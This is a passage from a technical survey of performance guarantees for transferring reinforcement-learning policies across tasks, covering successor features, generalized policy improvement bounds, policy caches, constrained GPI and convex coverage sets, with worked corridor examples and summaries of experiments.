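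The first term is the weight distance from the reward-only bound. The second is the distance between the same training task's dynamics and the new dynamics, multiplied by the size of that task's reward weights. The minimum over training tasks is taken over the sum of these two terms, so a single task has to be close in both rewards and dynamics. The third term is the error from using old dynamics after the first transition, and the fourth contains $\rho$, the largest error in the learned matrices. If all tasks share the same dynamics, the second and third terms vanish.

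The third term has a maximum where the second has a minimum, because a single estimate that is far too high can determine which action GPI takes. Suppose the library for the leaky corridor holds two policies for weights (1, 0). One was trained before the leak and goes left. The other was trained with the leak and goes up and then forward, which is optimal for the new task, so the first two terms are zero. But the old policy's estimate for "left" is 10, and no estimate for "up" exceeds 8.1. GPI therefore goes left and loses 0.56.

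Adding a policy to the library can weaken the guarantee here, though it never does with exact values. The theorem holds for any library, so the agent can leave out policies trained on very different dynamics. Without the old policy, the agent in this example would go up and lose nothing.

### Where the extra factor comes from

Take the same numbers as for the simulation lemma: $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa_{ij} = 0.01$ for every stored policy. Let $\phi_{\max}$ and the lengths of the weight vectors be 1, with identical rewards and no learning error. The first and fourth terms are then zero, and the bound is

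$$20\times\left(0+\frac{0.01}{0.1}+\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.01}+0\right)=20\times(0.1+0.9)=20.$$

The greatest possible loss is also 20, so the bound is vacuous. The simulation lemma gave 1.8 for reusing a stored policy.

The second term contributes 2 of the 20. This is slightly more than 1.8 because features may depend on the next state, so a change in the dynamics can also change the expected reward of a step. The third term contributes the other 18. By the simulation lemma, the value estimates can be off by up to 0.9, which already includes two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The GPI theorem then multiplies any error in the estimates by $2/(1-\gamma)$, here 20. An agent that runs its stored policy uses no value estimates, so it avoids this multiplication. For identical rewards, the bound is $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is vacuous once $\kappa$ reaches $(1-\gamma)^2$.

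The GPI theorem has to allow for arbitrary errors, such as estimates that make a bad action look good at every step. The errors of robust successor features have more structure, and using it removes the extra factor. Suppose all tasks share one reward function $r(s,a)$ with values between −1 and 1. Let $V_j$ be the value of stored policy $j$ under its own dynamics, and let $F(s)$ be the highest estimate for any action in state $s$. Each estimate consists of one step under the new dynamics followed by $V_j$. Since the old and new dynamics differ by at most $\kappa_{ij}$ on that step,

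$$V_j(s) \;\leq\; F(s)+\frac{\gamma\,\kappa_{ij}}{1-\gamma}.$$

When the agent acts on an estimate, the $V_j$ it was relying on for the next state can therefore exceed $F$ there by no more than this amount. Discounting and adding up these shortfalls over all steps, the agent earns at least $F$ minus $\gamma^2\kappa_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\kappa_{\max}$ belongs to the task with the most different dynamics. The task with the most similar dynamics guarantees that $F$ is itself at most $\gamma^2\kappa_{\min}/(1-\gamma)^2$ below the optimal value. The loss from any state is then at most

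$$\frac{\gamma^2(\kappa_{\min}+\kappa_{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is 1.62 in the example. The most different task still matters, but its effect no longer grows with the cube of the horizon.

### The grid experiment

Nikulski and colleagues tested the method in a textbook grid of three rows and four columns with one blocked cell. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and an episode ends when it reaches one of two cells on the right, the upper with a reward of +1 and the lower with −1. Each step has a small negative reward. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability $p$ and otherwise slips to either side with equal probability. When slipping is likely, the agent does better on a longer route that avoids the −1 cell. If the penalty per step is large enough, the best choice is the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 cell.

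They compared four methods. The full method trained in four environments, one for each combination of $p$ (0.65 or 0.95) and step reward (−0.02 or −0.2). A baseline, universal successor features approximators (USFA), trained in the same four environments but had no representation of the dynamics. A reward-only version of the method trained at $p = 0.8$ with both step rewards, and a dynamics-only version trained at a step reward of −0.1 with both values of $p$.

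The test covered 620 settings, combining every $p$ from 0.65 to 0.95 with every step reward from −0.20 to −0.01, both in steps of 0.01. The agents received the true weights of each test task. Value error is the average absolute difference from the optimal values, and policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent's action matches the optimal policy's.

| Method | Mean value error | Mean policy accuracy |
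|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Reward-only version | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Dynamics-only version | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The full method did best on both measures. USFA had its lowest errors at values of $p$ slightly below 0.8, the average of its two training values, as if it had learned one compromise for all dynamics. The dynamics-only version had the least accurate value estimates but the second-best policies, because errors in the estimates don't affect the policy when the same action still ranks highest. Small errors can also change which action ranks highest, so value error alone is a poor guide to loss. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide, since a wrong action may barely reduce the return or may send the agent into the bad cell.

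The test settings are mostly easy cases for the full method. Of the 620, four are its training settings, and all but 31 of the rest lie between those. The 31 have a step reward of −0.01, which is just outside the training range. The experiment therefore mainly tests interpolation, in a grid where one number determines the dynamics. The test was harder for the two restricted versions, because each trained in only two environments and along one axis. This may explain part of their disadvantage.

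The theorem doesn't explain the good results either. If the library consists of the four training tasks, the one whose dynamics differ most from the new task's is always at least 0.15 away in $p$, so $\kappa$ is at least 0.3. The third term alone then makes the bound vacuous for any discount factor of 0.6 or more. The network can also produce a policy for the new task's own weights. The distances are then zero, and the guarantee depends entirely on $\rho$. But $\rho$ is a worst-case error, which can't be determined from the averages reported for the experiment.

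In another test, the agents had to estimate both sets of weights from experience. Over the first 50 steps, robust successor features adapted in all the new environments, while USFA and the dynamics-only approach adapted in only some.

### Bounding the new optimal value

$\kappa$ counts every change in probability equally, even if the agent ends up in a state that is just as good. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, weight each change by the value of the state it leads to. For a new task $M$ and an old task $\bar{M}$, with rewards between 0 and 1, they define the local difference

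$$D_{sa} = |r(s,a)-\bar{r}(s,a)|+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar{V}^*(s')\,|p(s'|s,a)-\bar{p}(s'|s,a)|,$$

where $\bar{V}^*$ is the optimal value in the old task. The differences then accumulate along the paths the agent might take:

$$d_{sa} = D_{sa}+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}d_{s'a'}.$$

The optimal values of the two tasks differ by at most $d_{sa}$ at each state and action. Swapping the tasks' roles gives another bound, and we can use the smaller of the two.

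In the leaky loop, the old optimal value is 10 on the left and 0 on the right, so $D$ is $0.9\times0.1\times10 = 0.9$. Accumulating it gives $d = 0.9/(1-0.81) = 4.74$, which is exactly how far the loop's value falls. The classic simulation lemma gives 9 for the same change. Bounding the loss of a stored policy also requires a bound on how much a fixed policy's value changes, which Lecarpentier and colleagues prove in an appendix. For the policy that goes left from the start, the two bounds add up to 8.5.

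The paper uses the distance mainly to speed up learning. The RMax algorithm explores by assuming that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding $d_{sa}$ to the old optimal value gives a lower upper bound, so the agent can rule out poor actions sooner. The agent doesn't need to know either task completely, because the algorithm assumes the worst case wherever it lacks data. If the user knows a limit on how much tasks can differ, the bound is lower still.

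With high probability, the ceiling is never below the true optimal value. From this they conclude that old experience causes no negative transfer, in the sense that their upper bound on the number of samples the agent needs is no higher than the bound for RMax, which starts afresh. Copying old values directly has no such guarantee. In their example, a corridor ends in a fork, and the reward is on one branch in the old task and on the other in the new one. An agent that starts with the old values heads for the wrong branch and can take arbitrarily long to unlearn this.

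In the main experiment, the agent faced 15 tasks in an 11-by-11 grid, drawn from a set of five with different goal rewards and slip probabilities. Transfer helped from the second task onwards, whereas with an earlier method it helped only from the twelfth. Returns within a task typically began high, dropped while the agent explored unpromising areas, and then rose to the optimum. The guarantee allows that drop because it applies to the whole course of learning, and it does not cover how well an old policy performs on the first attempt.

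### Planning for the worst dynamics

Some agents must act in a new task without exploring it first. In *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider such an agent that can learn from several old environments. They assume that the rewards stay the same and that the agent knows a limit $\Gamma$ on the distance from each old environment's dynamics to those of the new one.

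The agent scores every policy by a number $f(\pi)$ that never exceeds the policy's true value $V(\pi)$ in the new environment, and it runs the policy $\pi_f$ with the highest score. Let $\zeta$ be the largest amount by which any score falls short of the true value. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$V(\pi^*) \;\leq\; f(\pi^*)+\zeta \;\leq\; f(\pi_f)+\zeta \;\leq\; V(\pi_f)+\zeta,$$

so the loss is at most $\zeta$. The score $f(\pi_f)$ is also a guaranteed minimum for what the agent will earn.

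To get such a score from one old environment, the agent computes the policy's value under the worst dynamics within distance $\Gamma$. In the corridor, suppose the agent has only an upper bound of 0.1 on the probability that may have moved at any step. In the worst case, each step then ends with probability 0.1 in the right loop, which gives no reward for weights (1, 0). The worst-case value is 5.26 for going left and 2.98 for going up and then forward. The agent goes left and gets a return of 5.74, a loss of 0.56, because it has no information that only the left loop leaks.

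The limit on $\zeta$ is no better than the one for reusing a stored policy. The new dynamics and the worst dynamics are each within $\kappa$ of the old ones, so they can be $2\kappa$ apart. For rewards between −1 and 1, the simulation lemma gives a limit of $2\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 1.8 in the earlier example. The method's advantages are its guaranteed minimum and the way it combines several environments. In the better of the two schemes, the agent uses the old environment with the highest worst-case value at each state and action. Because these values are all lower bounds, adding another environment can raise the guaranteed minimum but never lower it. GPI with robust successor features also takes a maximum, but the estimates it compares may be too high.

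The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the radius $\Gamma$. If it is too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the set that the agent considered, and the guaranteed minimum no longer holds. If it is as large as possible, the set contains all conceivable dynamics and the old environments provide no information. Zhang and colleagues simulated a can-collecting robot that receives a large penalty whenever a search fails. Searches succeeded with probability 0.85 to 0.9 in the seven old environments but only 0.1 in the new one. Two methods without pessimism collected little reward there because they overestimated the chance of success. The pessimistic agents used a radius of 0.8, exactly the gap between 0.9 and 0.1, which someone who had never seen the new environment would have had no obvious reason to choose.

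| Approach | What must be known | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing one stored policy | A limit on the change in dynamics | A limit on that policy's loss |
| Robust successor features (Nikulski and colleagues) | Reward features, dynamics components and the new task's weights for both | A limit on the loss of GPI |
| Lipschitz lifelong learning (Lecarpentier and colleagues) | Shared states and actions, with data from the new task as the agent explores | With high probability, a ceiling on the new optimal value and no slower learning than from scratch |
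| Pessimistic transfer (Zhang and colleagues) | Identical rewards and a limit on the distance from every old environment | A minimum for what the chosen policy earns |

All four approaches require the old and new tasks to have the same states and actions. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) drops that requirement. A bisimulation metric counts two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close, so it can compare states from different environments, such as a small robot's maze and a larger robot's. The user matches each new state to an old one, and the policy acts as it would have acted there. In the follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the bound on the loss depends on the distance between matched states, how well the matched actions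 correspond and how far the policy was from optimal in its original environment. Calculating these distances exactly requires knowing the rewards and dynamics of both environments, and if the problem is small enough, someone with that knowledge could solve the new task directly.

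## Tighter guarantees from solutions already stored

The distance bounds use the weights of the training tasks but not the returns of the stored policies, which the library also records. When only the reward changes, these returns limit how well any policy could do on a new task, and this limit is often much lower than the one implied by distance.

### A ceiling on the optimal value

Fix a starting state and write $\psi^{\pi}$ for a policy's successor features there. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, write the optimal value of the task with weights $w$ as

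$$V^*(w) = \max_{\pi}\, \psi^{\pi}\cdot w.$$

Each policy's value is linear in $w$. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant also multiplies the optimal value by that constant.

Now suppose the new task is a non-negative combination of training tasks, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i$ with every $\alpha_i \geq 0$, and let $\pi^*$ be optimal for it. Then

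$$V^*(w) = \psi^{\pi^*}\cdot w = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\psi^{\pi^*}\cdot w_i \;\leq\; \sum_i \alpha_i V^*(w_i),$$

because $\pi^*$ can't do better on training task $i$ than that task's own optimal policy. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, proved this ceiling along with a version that allows for errors.

With exact values, GPI earns at least as much reward as any stored policy, so the best stored policy's return is a floor on GPI's return. The loss is at most the ceiling minus this floor. In the corridor example with $w = (1,1)$, the ceiling is $10 + 10 = 20$ and the floor is 10, so the loss is at most 10, compared with 20 from the weight-distance bound. With $w = (1, 0.1)$, the ceiling is 11 and the floor is still 10, so the loss is at most 1 instead of 2.

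If stored policy $j$ provides the floor, the difference is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\big(V^*(w_i) - \psi^{\pi_j}\cdot w_i\big),$$

the weighted sum of that policy's losses on the training tasks. Going left loses nothing on (1, 0) and 10 on (0, 1), so the bound for $(1, y)$ is $10y$. The agent can calculate these losses from its library, whereas the distance bound has to assume the worst about them.

The distance bound with a correction for constant offsets also gave $10y$, because the corridor's loops yield the largest possible reward at every step. The ceiling helps more when rewards are rare. Suppose each of two training tasks gives a one-time reward of 1 for picking up a different object, and the new task gives 0.5 for each object. Neither training task has an optimal value above 1, so the ceiling is at most 1. The bound from weight distance is about 14 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and feature vectors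 of length 1.

Distance can still give a tighter bound than the ceiling does. Suppose an agent can collect +1 or −1 of a feature at every step and has trained on the tasks (1, 0) and (−1, 0.01). The new task (1, 0.01) is 0.01 away from the first, so distance gives a bound of 0.2. The new task also equals twice the first task plus the second. The policy for the first task loses about 20 on the second, so the ceiling gives a bound of about 20.

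### A separate ceiling for each action

A policy with successor features (10, 10) would earn 10 on each training task, the same as the stored policy, and 20 on the task (1, 1). Such a policy is consistent with the two stored values, so no ceiling calculated from them alone can be below 20.

The stored successor features also give a value for every first action. The same inequality holds for each action separately, and the highest of these ceilings is a ceiling for the state. With $w = (1,1)$, the ceiling is $10 + 0 = 10$ for "left", $0 + 10 = 10$ for "right", and $8.1 + 8.1 = 16.2$ for "up". The bound on the loss drops from 10 to 6.2, while the actual loss is 2.6.

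With $w = (1, 0.1)$, the three ceilings are 10, 1 and 8.91. The floor is also 10, so going left is certainly optimal and the loss is zero. This remains true up to $y \approx 0.23$.

### Policy caches: reuse or train

Nemecek and Parr use the ceiling and floor to decide whether a new task needs a new policy. Their agent keeps a cache of successor features, one set for each policy, and starts with policies for a few base tasks. For each new task, it follows three steps:

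1. Find the lowest ceiling at the start state. Several combinations of training tasks may produce the same $w$, and each gives a valid ceiling. A linear programme finds the non-negative $\alpha_i$ that minimise $\sum_i \alpha_i V^*(w_i)$ subject to $\sum_i \alpha_i w_i = w$.
2. Find the floor, the highest value that any stored policy gives to any action in that state.
3. Divide the difference by the size of the floor. If the result is above a chosen tolerance, train a new policy and add it to the cache. Otherwise, reuse the stored policies.

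Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the corridor agent receives the task (1, 1). The difference and the floor are both 10, so the ratio is 1 and the agent trains. It learns to go up and then forward, which has a value of 12.6. The next task, (1, 0.5), is halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its ceiling is $(10 + 12.6)/2 = 11.3$. The ratio is now 0.13, which is below the tolerance, so the agent reuses its stored solutions. The ceiling bounds the loss at 1.3, whereas weight distance would bound it at 10.

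With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent would train on (1, 0.5) and learn to go left, which it could already do. The training would still tighten later guarantees, because with a stored value of 10 at both (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), the ceiling for every task between them is 10, and going left reaches it.

The ratio's one weakness is that it depends on the zero point of the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward of the new task raises its ceiling and floor by 10 each, so for (1, 1) the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5 although the possible loss is the same. A tolerance therefore means little until someone fixes the zero point.

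### How many policies the caches saved

Nemecek and Parr tested the procedure in three environments. For convenience, they trained all the policies in advance and then replayed the tasks in thousands of random orders to see which policies an agent would have requested.

The first environment was a grid with twelve objects on separate paths. Each of the twelve base tasks gave a reward of 2 for one object and 1 for reaching the goal. The agent then faced 1,573 further tasks, each an equal mixture of two to five base tasks. With a tolerance of 0.1, it avoided training a new policy for about two-thirds of these tasks, or roughly 1,000. The paper also plots the ceiling implied by the distance bound of Barreto and colleagues. The gap between that ceiling and the paper's own, lower ceiling is much larger than the gap between the paper's ceiling and floor.

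In the second environment, the agent crossed a grid with seven types of terrain. The 128 tasks differed in which types carried a low penalty and which carried one thirty times as high. Even a tolerance of 0.01 cut the number of stored policies by about a third, because many tasks had nearly the same best route.

The third environment was a simulated arm with twelve targets, where a neural network estimated the successor features. In 286 tasks, the agent was rewarded for touching two or three targets. A higher tolerance left the agent with fewer policies and a much higher ceiling, but hardly changed the floor. The policies for single targets already performed well on these tasks, so most of the extra training improved the guarantee rather than the behaviour. An agent can't determine this beforehand, because the optimal value could lie anywhere between the floor and the ceiling.

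In all three environments, the new tasks were non-negative combinations of the base tasks, and the agent received the features. *Lever* (2026) considers a stricter setting, in which the library is fixed and the agent can't collect new data, so it can't train further when the guarantee is poor.

### Errors in the stored values

If the value of policy $i$ on its own task is off by up to $\epsilon_i$, the ceiling rises by $\sum_i \alpha_i \epsilon_i$, and the floor falls by the error in the best stored policy's value on the new task. In the corridor with $w = (1,1)$ and errors of 0.1, the ceiling is 20.2 and the floor is 9.9, so the bound on the loss rises from 10 to 10.3.

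This small increase applies to an agent that picks one stored policy and runs it. With GPI, the same errors can cause a loss of up to 2, so running a single policy can have the better guarantee, even if GPI usually earns more reward.

Poor training is more dangerous than inaccurate evaluation. The ceiling relies on the optimal values of the training tasks, so it can be too low when the library stores values from suboptimal policies. Suppose two training tasks each have an optimal value of 10, but their policies reach only 6. The calculated ceiling for an equal mixture is then 6, although some policy might earn as much as 10. Worse training therefore makes the new task appear safer. Correcting this requires adding $\alpha_j\eta_j$ to the ceiling for each stored policy $j$ that may lose up to $\eta_j$ on its own task.

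Nemecek and Parr don't account for errors in the stored values when deciding whether to train a new policy. They suggest estimating these errors by running each policy on the task it was trained on. This would expose an inaccurate value estimate, but not whether a better policy exists. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one stored value must be wrong.

### Negative coefficients

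The task (1, −1) is not a non-negative combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Kim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the ceiling to any linear combination of training tasks. For a task with a negative coefficient, they use the least that a policy could earn on it. If no policy earns less than $C_i$ on task $i$, then $\alpha_i$ times what $\pi^*$ earns there is at most $\alpha_i C_i$, and the ceiling for action $a$ in state $s$ is

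$$U(s,a) = \sum_{\alpha_i \geq 0}\alpha_i\, Q_i^{\pi_i^*}(s,a) + \sum_{\alpha_i < 0}\alpha_i\, C_i.$$

In the corridor example, rewards on the task (0, 1) are never negative, so $C$ can be 0. The ceiling for $w = (1,-1)$ is then 10, and going left achieves it. For $w = (-1,-1)$, the ceiling is 0 and the floor is −8.1, the stored value of going up. GPI loses nothing here because it goes up, comes back and repeats this forever, so it never enters a loop and its return is 0.

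The simplest choice of $C_i$ is the lowest reward on task $i$ divided by $1-\gamma$, but this can be much too low. If the task's only penalty is 5 and the agent can incur it only once, $C_i$ is −50 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and a coefficient of −1 adds 50 to the ceiling. Kim and colleagues suggest learning the minimum value in each state instead.

Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, handle negative coefficients by learning a second value function for each training task, which gives the minimum value over policies. The worst policy for a reward is the best policy for its negative, so learning the minimum amounts to adding the task $-w_i$ to the training set, which turns the negative coefficient into a positive one.

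### Constrained GPI

Kim and colleagues use the bounds to correct a neural network while it is in use. The network is a universal successor features approximator, which takes a task's weights as input and estimates the successor features of a policy for that task. It produces an estimate for any weights, but the estimate may be far off if the weights are unlike those used in training. The stored policies have known values, so they provide a floor $L$ and a ceiling $U$ for each action. Constrained GPI moves any estimate outside this range to the nearer limit,

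$$\min\big(\max(\tilde{Q}(s,a),\, L(s,a)),\, U(s,a)\big),$$

and takes the action with the highest result.

Suppose a network trained only on (1, 0) and (0, 1) receives the weights (1, −1) in the corridor example and estimates 12 for "right", whose true value is −10. The ceiling is 0 for "right" and 8.1 for "up", and the floor and ceiling for "left" are both 10. The agent goes left whatever the network outputs, because the floor for "left" is higher than the ceilings for "right" and "up".

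If the bounds are correct, moving an estimate into the range between them never takes it further from the optimal value, but it can still lead the agent to choose a worse action. Suppose two actions have optimal values of 8 and 5, estimates of 12 and 11, and upper bounds of 9 and 10. The correction lowers the estimates to 9 and 10, which reduces both errors but makes the agent prefer the second action. An agent that uses only its stored policies gains nothing from constrained GPI, because it already chooses actions by the lower bound.

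The first experiments used Scavenger, an 11-by-11 grid with 20 objects of two or four types. The networks trained on tasks that each rewarded one type, and the test tasks gave every type a weight of either 1 or −1. Only the task with all weights equal to 1 was a non-negative combination of training tasks. Constrained GPI outperformed ordinary GPI with the same networks, and it matched or beat networks penalized during training for violating the bounds.

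| | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Highest action values raised to the floor | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| Highest action values lowered to the ceiling | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| Actions changed | 22.1% | 20.8% |

The networks often gave values outside the bounds, mostly overestimates. With four types, nearly all the corrections came from the upper bound, which has no equivalent in an ordinary policy library.

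The second environment was Reacher, a simulated arm with four goals. A weight of −1 means the arm should stay away from a goal, although training had only rewarded approaching one. Constrained GPI had a larger advantage on the harsh tasks, those with at least as many weights of −1 as of 1. On some of the others, the methods performed about equally. Gains tended to be larger on tasks where the bounds changed more actions, which supports the idea that the corrections caused the improvement.

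In DeepMind Lab, a simulated three-dimensional room, the agent saw only images and had to learn its own features. One set of agents trained on goals in the left half of the room and was tested on goals in the right half. Another trained on goals near the centre and was tested on goals further out. Constrained GPI did better in both cases, but all methods did much worse on the distant goals. The theorem gives no firm guarantee here, because two learned features may not reproduce the rewards exactly and the values used for the bounds come from the same network.

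In practice, Kim and colleagues left the error terms out of the bounds. In Scavenger and Reacher, they also scaled each score by the lowest and highest returns any of their agents obtained on that task. The results can therefore be used to compare the methods, but not to measure how much reward the agents lost relative to the optimum.

### Rewards that combine in other ways

A new reward can combine old ones in ways other than a weighted sum. For example, a designer might want a robot to earn the larger or the smaller of two rewards at each step. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) study when applying the same function to the stored optimal values gives a bound on the new task's optimal value.

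| New reward at each step | Optimal value of the new task |
|---|---|
| Larger of the old rewards ("or") | At least the largest old value |
| Smaller of the old rewards ("and") | At most the smallest old value |
| Negative of the old reward ("not") | At least the negative of the old value |
| Non-negative weighted sum | At most the same weighted sum |

The first row holds because the new reward is never below either old one, so every stored policy earns at least its old value. In general, the function $f$ gives a ceiling if it is concave and satisfies $f(x+y) \geq f(x)+f(y)$, $f(\gamma x) \geq \gamma f(x)$ and $f(\max_a Q) \geq \max_a f(Q)$. It gives a floor if it is convex and the three inequalities are reversed. When the dynamics are deterministic, $f$ does not have to be concave or convex.

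Only one side of each bound follows directly from the stored solutions. The other depends on the optimal value of an auxiliary task, whose reward measures how far the combined values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. Solving that task may be as hard as solving the new one. Adamczyk and colleagues note that one can instead use the auxiliary task's highest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, but this brings back the factor that makes distance bounds large.

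They also let the agent act on the combined values directly, and the corridor example shows the risk. If the new reward is the smaller of the two features, only the forward loop gives any reward, and going up and then forward is worth 6.3. At the start, the smaller of the two stored values is 0 for "left", 0 for "right" and 8.1 for "up", so the agent goes up. In the corridor, the smaller value is 7 for "forward" and 9 for "back", because going back leads to the left loop under one policy and to the right loop under the other. The agent therefore goes back and then up again forever, earning nothing, although every ceiling it used was correct. Adamczyk and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of such a policy, but it requires the value of the auxiliary task.

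Their experiment used the safer "or" combination in a six-by-six grid, where one training task rewarded the left side and the other the bottom. A new network learned the combined task while the floor corrected its values. Penalising violations of the floor during training removed them fastest. Correcting the values only when the agent acted also led to high rewards, but the network's values stayed inaccurate. Either old policy solves this combined task, so reward alone is a weak test.

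If the stored values are within $\epsilon$ of the true values and the output of $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, the combined value is off by at most $L\epsilon$. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds from any value estimate without requiring solved tasks, using only the data the agent collects while learning.

### Ruling out actions before training

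If the upper bound on one action's value is below the lower bound on another's in the same state, the first action can't be optimal, and an agent training on the new task can ignore it. Vora and Zhang's method for finding such actions starts with an upper bound from combined tasks and a lower bound from the best and worst values on each training task, then tightens both. It caps each action's upper bound at the reward for the step plus $\gamma$ times the highest upper bound in the next state. If several next states are possible, it uses the most favourable one for the upper bound and the least favourable one for the lower bound. If the initial bounds are correct, the method never removes an optimal action.

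In the corridor example with $w = (1,1)$, the ceiling for "up" starts at 16.2. "Forward" is worth exactly 14, and the ceiling for "back" soon drops below that, so the ceiling for "up" falls to $0.9 \times 14 = 12.6$. The floor for "up" also rises to 12.6. "Left" and "right" have ceilings of only 10, so the agent discards both and has solved the task without trying it.

Vora and Zhang report the same result in deterministic versions of their test environments. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the method requires knowing the possible next states and the rewards. In a deterministic environment, these form a complete model, so tightening the bounds amounts to planning with that model.

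In random environments, the method still learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and than starting from GPI values, but its advantage shrank as the number of possible next states grew. When the best behaviour on the new task was unlike any stored policy, starting from GPI values was sometimes worse than learning from scratch. For non-linear combinations, such as the cube of a sum, Vora and Zhang use approximate bounds, which can remove an optimal action.

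These methods all assume that the dynamics stay the same. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) proves guarantees for an agent that learns upper and lower bounds on value from data, and suggests learning them in a related environment next. The guarantee would then probably include an extra term for the distance between the two environments.

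## Choosing which tasks to train on

With a policy cache, any decision to train comes after a new task arrives. Someone who can choose the training tasks in advance can instead start with the largest loss bound they will accept, calculate the distance that gives it, and choose training tasks so that every task of interest lies within that distance of at least one of them. This distance is the coverage radius, and the smallest training set that achieves it requires the least training.

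### Covering the space of weights

Each stored policy is optimal for every positive multiple of its training task's vector, so the training tasks need to cover only the directions of possible task vectors, not their lengths. The scale-corrected bound on the loss is $\sin\theta$ times a loose upper limit on any policy's loss, where $\theta$ is the angle between the new task and the nearest training task. The bound is therefore at most 10% of that limit when $\theta$ is at most 5.7 degrees.

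With two features, the directions form a circle. Each training task covers 5.7 degrees on either side, or about 11.5 degrees in all, so covering the circle takes 32 evenly spaced tasks. In the corridor example, the policies trained on these tasks guarantee a loss of at most 2 for any weights of length 1. If the weights are never negative, only a quarter of the circle needs covering, and 8 tasks are enough.

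With three features, the directions form a sphere, and each training task covers a round patch with about 0.25% of its surface. That takes at least 399 policies, and in fact more, because round patches have to overlap to leave no gaps. For $d$ features, the number of policies $N$ satisfies

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{2}{(\sin\theta)^{d-1}},$$

so for the 10% target it is at least $2\times10^{d-1}$. Dividing the area of the sphere by the area of a patch gives a sharper minimum:

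| Number of features | Policies needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 399 |
| 4 | 4,700 |
| 6 | 590,000 |
| 12 | 850 billion |

The robot arm has twelve features. Even if negative weights are ruled out, meeting the 10% target requires at least about 200 million policies. Relaxing the target to 50% lowers the minimum to about 15,000, even with negative weights included.

### Covering behaviour

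In the corridor example, 32 training runs would mostly repeat one another, because from the start state there are only four behaviours to learn:

| Behaviour | Successor features | Directions for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the left loop | (10, 0) | −90° to 30° |
| Go up, then forward | (6.3, 6.3) | 30° to 60° |
| Enter the right loop | (0, 10) | 60° to 180° |
| Shuttle between start and corridor | (0, 0) | 180° to 270° |

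A library with these four policies contains an optimal policy for every $w$. GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy, so its loss from the start is zero for every task in the family. The number of policies depends on the environment, not on how small a loss the designer will accept.

Base tasks can span the rewards without producing a library that covers the useful behaviours. Barreto and colleagues show this with a variation on their 2018 navigation room, where each of the four base tasks gave a reward of 1 for one type of object. If each gave −1 instead, weighted sums of the four rewards would still produce the same family of tasks, but standing still would be optimal in every base task. With four policies that stand still, GPI would assign no extra value to a step towards an object several steps away, because every stored policy would stop before reaching it.

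One can anticipate this from the distance bound, because a task with only positive weights is more than 90 degrees from each negative base task. Training on the negative base tasks therefore gives it no better guarantee than not training at all. Barreto and colleagues left open how to find a "behavioural basis", a set of policies from which GPI performs well across all tasks.

### The convex coverage set

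Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, answer this question for rewards inside the span. They use an idea from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several goals and a user decides how much each one matters. Let $\psi^{\pi}$ be a policy's successor features averaged over the starting states, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weight vectors of interest. The convex coverage set is

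$$\{\psi^{\pi} : \text{there is a } w \in \mathcal{W} \text{ with } \psi^{\pi}\cdot w \geq \psi^{\pi'}\cdot w \text{ for every policy } \pi'\}.$$

For every task, a convex coverage set contains the successor features of at least one optimal policy. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains every direction, the smallest such set consists of the corners of the smallest convex shape around the successor features of all policies, viewed as points in space. In the corridor example, these corners are the four vectors in the table.

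With a library that forms a convex coverage set, GPI is optimal for every $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$, but only on average over the starting states. A policy can be optimal from the start and still act badly in states it never reaches, so an agent that begins in one of those states may lose reward. The distance bound, by contrast, applies from every state.

Alegre and colleagues restrict $\mathcal{W}$ to weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes tasks that penalise a feature, because rescaling by a positive number can't make a negative weight non-negative. They describe the restriction as no loss of generality, on the grounds that rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. If one policy collects more of every feature than any other policy, it is the whole convex coverage set for non-negative weights, and the library then has no policy for a task that penalises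 one of the features. A designer can include penalties by adding the negative of each feature to the list, which doubles $d$ but requires no further learning of successor features for a stored policy.

### Training where the loss could be largest

The algorithm of Alegre and colleagues, SFOLS, finds the set without training in every direction. It begins with the $d$ tasks that each reward a single feature, then repeats three steps:

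1. Find the corner weights, the tasks at which the value of the best stored policy changes slope because a different policy becomes the best.
2. At each corner, compute Nemecek and Parr's ceiling on the optimal value and subtract the value of the best stored policy.
3. Train on the corner with the largest difference, and store the policy if its successor features are new.

The process stops when there are no corners left to try. It doesn't need to check other tasks because, between corners, the value of the best stored policy changes linearly, while the optimal value is convex. The gap between the two is therefore also convex, so it is largest at a corner.

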